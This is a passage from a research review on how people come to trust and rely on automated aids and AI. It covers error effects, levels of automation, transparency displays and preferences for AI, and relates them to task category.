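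People take an aid's reliability into account, but imperfectly. Patton notes that they usually underestimate how reliable an aid is. Sometimes they follow an aid about as often as it is right, which is called probability matching and can reduce their accuracy. If an aid chooses between two options and is right 80% of the time, a user with no other information does best by always following it. A user who follows it on a random 80% of occasions and picks the other option on the rest will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

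An aid's errors also change trust more than its successes do. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found this when people supervised a system with an aid for identifying and managing faults. This can be reasonable. Suppose a user thinks an aid is equally likely to be a good one, right 95% of the time, or a poor one, right 70% of the time. One correct recommendation raises the chance that it is the good one from 50% to 58%. One error instead lowers that chance to 14%, and it then takes about six correct recommendations to bring it back to 50%.

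Trust may depend on which errors users see as well as how many. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested this with an aid for detecting targets. Some participants saw the aid make mistakes on easy images, where a person could see the answer without help, while others saw it make mistakes only on difficult ones. Those who had seen easy mistakes trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the difficult images, and performed worse as a result. It made little difference whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms. Participants probably assumed that an aid that failed on easy images would not be much good on difficult ones.

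It is often wrong to infer that current AI will fail at hard tasks because it fails at easy ones. Language models that solve research problems in physics can still miscount coffee mugs, and a user who saw that mistake might ignore their correct answers in physics. If so, people's trust in an aid on knowledge-based tasks would depend partly on its mistakes in skill- or rule-based tasks.

However, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a newer study, did not find this effect. In its experiment, 577 people could use a generative AI to make diagrams, and the researchers made the AI fail on 10%, 30% or 50% of either the easier or the harder ones. People used the AI less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. People may have become used to AI with uneven abilities, or a mistake in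 an easy diagram may look less foolish than missing an obvious target. The earlier result may therefore not extend to every kind of aid.

### Expecting perfection

An error also reduces trust more if the user expected none. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

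People notice and remember a machine's mistakes because they expect it to perform almost perfectly. This expectation might differ between task categories. For example, most people would probably expect a machine to add up a column of figures without error but would forgive some mistakes in diagnosing a rare disease. The same error rate would then reduce trust more on the rule-based task, the reverse of the usual ordering. None of the experiments described here tested this.

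### How much of the decision the aid makes

Aids for the same task can do different amounts of the work. An aid for emergency landings could show how far the aircraft can glide, recommend a landing site, or fly the aircraft there. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments on the effects of automating more of a task. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people knew less about what was going on and coped worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing an action.

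Those results concern performance, but the degree of automation may also affect how closely reliance follows trust. In one study from Patton's review, with 360 people, the correlation between trust and compliance was weak with a lower degree of automation (0.30) and weaker still with a higher one (0.09).

Dividing a task can work better than having the person and the machine both make the whole decision. For example, a landing aid could calculate which sites are within gliding distance, and the pilot could then decide which of them would allow a survivable landing. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the work. The earlier 2024 analysis found no significant benefit, but only three of its experiments assigned separate parts in advance. Designers can divide a task this way at any of Rasmussen's levels.

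### Whether the aid shows its reasoning

Showing the reasoning behind a recommendation can help users tell good advice from bad. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested this with 131 students who chose uncrewed vehicles for military missions. The best vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and each factor had a stated weight. An aid recommended one of two vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

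Each student completed 100 missions with a basic display, which showed how the aid weighted each factor. In another 100, the display also showed which conditions the aid took into account, such as features of the environment, and how it predicted they would affect both plans. About half of the students also saw a confidence rating for each recommendation, either "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

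With the fuller display, students were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. They also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. The confidence information had no overall effect. Students did use it, but when the aid was less confident, they rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. The researchers found no sign that low confidence prompted students to study the reasoning, which might have made the two displays work well together.

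Transparency doesn't always have this effect. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in two of their earlier studies, fuller displays mostly helped people accept good advice and made them more inclined to agree in general. Another group found that more transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad. The evidence on confidence information is mixed too. In one study, pilots who saw an aid's current confidence in its advice about ice on the aircraft followed less bad advice, but many rejected all advice with a low confidence rating.

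Explanations may work best when users can find out whether the aid was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis for *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study gave people about 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. When people got explanations without feedback, the human–AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain this result.

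This could make transparency less useful for knowledge-based tasks. The students choosing vehicles could compare the display with stated weights, which made the task largely rule-based. Someone reading the reasoning behind a long-term plan has no such rule to check it against and may wait months to learn whether the plan worked.

### Perceived capability and personal treatment

People often form a preference before they have seen an aid work. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies (82,078 participants) that compared attitudes or behaviour towards AI and humans. They proposed that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. When both conditions held, people did prefer AI (d = 0.27, on a scale much like Hedges' g). Otherwise, they preferred humans (d = −0.50).

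MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or estimating a painting's period. They are reluctant to use it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films because they want someone to consider them as individuals, even though AI does these tasks at least as well as people.

The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* also tests whether other features of a task matter. Coders rated 93 kinds of decision for how much emotion and how much logical reasoning each involved. In the table, positive numbers mean people preferred AI. The first two rows leave out eight outliers.

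| Kind of decision | AI rated more capable | AI rated less capable |
|---|---|---|
| Little need for personal treatment | 0.27 | −0.47 |
| Strong need for personal treatment | −0.43 | −0.36 |
| Little emotion involved | 0.07 | −0.53 |
| Much emotion involved | 0.18 | −0.50 |

Preferences hardly differ between emotional and unemotional decisions once capability is considered. The need for personal treatment still matters, but only where AI seems capable. The amount of reasoning a decision involved did not significantly predict preference when the researchers combined it with the need for personal treatment. Of these ratings, the amount of reasoning is the closest to Rasmussen's levels, but it is not very close, since reasoning can mean applying familiar rules of logic.

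Outside coders rated the decisions, so their view of the AI's capability may not match the participants'. The analysis also includes experiments by Castelo and colleagues and by Logg and colleagues, so it does not independently support their findings. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) separately analysed consumer studies and found a small average preference against AI (d = −0.21) that varied with the domain and the label used for the AI.

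### Which factors could explain an effect of category?

Task category could affect trust or reliance through some of these factors. Relative ability is the clearest candidate, because the aid and the user may each perform differently on knowledge-based tasks than on rule-based ones. Self-confidence is another, since people often feel less sure of themselves when no familiar rule fits. Perceived capability and expectations of perfection could also differ by task if people believe that machines are good at following rules and bad at reasoning. The aid's visible record could differ too, if the aid makes more mistakes on knowledge-based tasks or if those mistakes take longer to discover.

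How much an aid automates and whether it shows its reasoning are largely independent of task category, because designers can change either without changing the task. Two aids in the same category can also have different track records, as in the insurance office. The need for personal treatment depends on the task but does not follow from its skill, rule or knowledge level. For example, recommending a film may feel more personal than forecasting sales, even though it may take less reasoning.

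These factors are unlikely to rank in the same order everywhere. Sheridan (2019), in the conceptual paper *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, contrasts a nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown system with a coffee machine. The shutdown system has to work every time, and hardly anything else about it matters, but a buyer may return a perfectly working coffee machine because its instructions make no sense.

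Suppose task category lowers people's self-confidence, and low self-confidence leads them to use the aid. A regression that includes both category and self-confidence may then show no effect of category, even though category influenced use of the aid by changing self-confidence.

The different ways task category affects reliance can also offset each other. An aid may be less reliable on a knowledge-based task than on other tasks but outperform its user by more, as with the aid for finding a leaking steam generator. A well-calibrated user would then trust the aid less but have more reason to rely on it.
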